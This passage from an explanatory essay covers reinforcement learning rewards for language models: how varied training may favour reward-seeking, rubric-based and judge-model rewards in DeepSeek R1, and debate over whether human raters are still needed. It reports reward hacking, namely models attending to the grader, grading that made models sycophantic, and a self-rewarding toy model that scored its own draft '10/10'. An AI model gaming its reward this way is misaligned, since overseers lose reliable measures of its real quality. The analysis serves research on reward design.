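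*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring such pressures. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

In an example with invented numbers, a trick works in only one environment, and each round of training there makes it 1.5 times as common relative to honest problem-solving. Reward-seeking is less effective and becomes only 1.2 times as common per round, but it does so in any environment. After 20 rounds in a single environment, the trick has grown about 3,300-fold and reward-seeking 38-fold. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets two rounds and grows 2.25-fold, while reward-seeking still grows 38-fold. Reward-seeking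 would then end up more common than each trick even if it had started ten times rarer.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before it dominates, but enough variety always seems to make it dominate.

This is awkward for developers, because varied training is a standard defence against narrow tricks and, on this account, works well against them. But it leaves behaviour that earns reward everywhere, including both real skill and attention to the grader. So far the argument rests mainly on theory and toy models. The o3 study followed one run over time and did not compare varied with uniform training, so its results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it.

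### Turning a rubric into a reward

Most requests to chatbots have no answer that a program can look up. Developers have tried to extend automatic checking to these requests in steps, with each step relying more on a judge.

The smallest step is to have a language model compare an answer with a known correct one, which leaves the model little to decide. An exact match can wrongly reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that ByteDance, another Chinese company, turned to language models as evaluators because fixed rules fail in such cases.

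A *rubric* goes further. It is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with weights, and a judge model decides whether each one is met. The reward is the weighted share:

r = (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_n c_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

where c_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tenant asks for an explanation of a lease. The rubric gives 4 points for stating the notice period correctly, 3 for explaining what happens if the tenant leaves early, 2 for avoiding legal jargon and 1 for staying under 200 words. An answer with the wrong notice period that does everything else scores 0.6. An answer that gets the notice period right and is short, but misses the other two criteria, scores 0.5. GRPO would then push the policy toward the wrong notice period. The author of the rubric could prevent this by giving zero to any answer with a factual error, but only after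 noticing the problem.

Unlike a pass-or-fail check, a rubric gives partial credit, so the model can still learn from a group of attempts when none is fully right. Rubrics are also easier to inspect than a reward model, which doesn't give readable reasons for its scores.

DeepSeek's helpfulness training is a loose version of the idea, because its instructions for the judge amount to a short rubric without weights. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, had to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the two candidates, assess whether each was helpful, relevant and concise, consider creativity where it mattered, and note missing information. It then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. DeepSeek averaged four verdicts on each pair, with the answers in random order so that position would not matter. It kept only pairs with a clear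 difference, balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers, and trained a reward model to predict the results.

The gains were large on the tests meant to reflect what users like:

| Test | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training | Before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
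| ArenaHard (user preference) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on checked answers raised the mathematics score and had little effect on the other two. The final stage, which added the preference rewards, raised those two with little further change in mathematics. Each reward improved roughly what it measured, but the final stage combined several rewards and kinds of data, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the preference rewards.

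A more specific reason to discount the ArenaHard figure is that R1 was trained on the judgments of a DeepSeek model that used ArenaHard's own prompt format. Another language model, GPT-4, scores the benchmark. If both models favor a certain tone or layout, that shared bias raises R1's score and goes undetected.

The problems of a learned judge also return during training, which is why DeepSeek limited use of one to 400 steps. The criteria can be at fault too, as with the grading instructions that made models more sycophantic.

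In an extreme case, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter model set its own reward without any criteria, as described in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. After each answer, the software asked the model for a score from 0 to 9 and used that number as the reward in GRPO. Training favoured answers that received high scores, though it did not directly reward the model for giving them. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting point and got 60 somewhat different results, including a Party loyalist, a model that produced hyphenated nonsense, and one that declared its own draft "a full Band 10/10". The last of these is a plain example of an answer that persuades its judge instead of improving, although this was a toy project with a weak model.

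### Have the raters gone, or only moved?

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek conclude that reasoning no longer depends on human labels, but on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. They argue that human examples can hold a model back, because a model that imitates people inherits their limits and their habit of leaving out the checking and second thoughts that lead to an answer. They expect this kind of training to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate. R1-Zero's record in mathematics is good evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on human labels, since nobody ranked any of its answers.

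The opposing view is that people still do the judging, only earlier and less visibly. People wrote the competition questions and worked out the reference answers. DeepSeek's tests for programming problems were only as good as its collection of programs already known to be right or wrong. Its researchers decided to exclude proofs, accept some loss of accuracy to reduce language mixing, and count concision as part of helpfulness. The weights in a rubric are explicit judgments about what matters, and people who disagree about an answer will disagree about the weights too.

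For mathematics with a single numerical answer, the first view seems mostly right, because the human contribution is small, settled and reusable. The further a task is from that, the better the second view describes it. When a judge model weighs tone against completeness, the developer is again using a learned reward, though its instructions are easier to see.

Someone writing a test or rubric also has to imagine what the policy will write, whereas a rater can see it. The professionals studied by Shankar and colleagues revised their criteria while reading outputs, but someone who writes the criteria once and leaves the machine to run cannot do this. R1-Zero's checker gave full marks to correct answers even when the model mixed languages in its reasoning, and it took human readers to decide that this was a fault.
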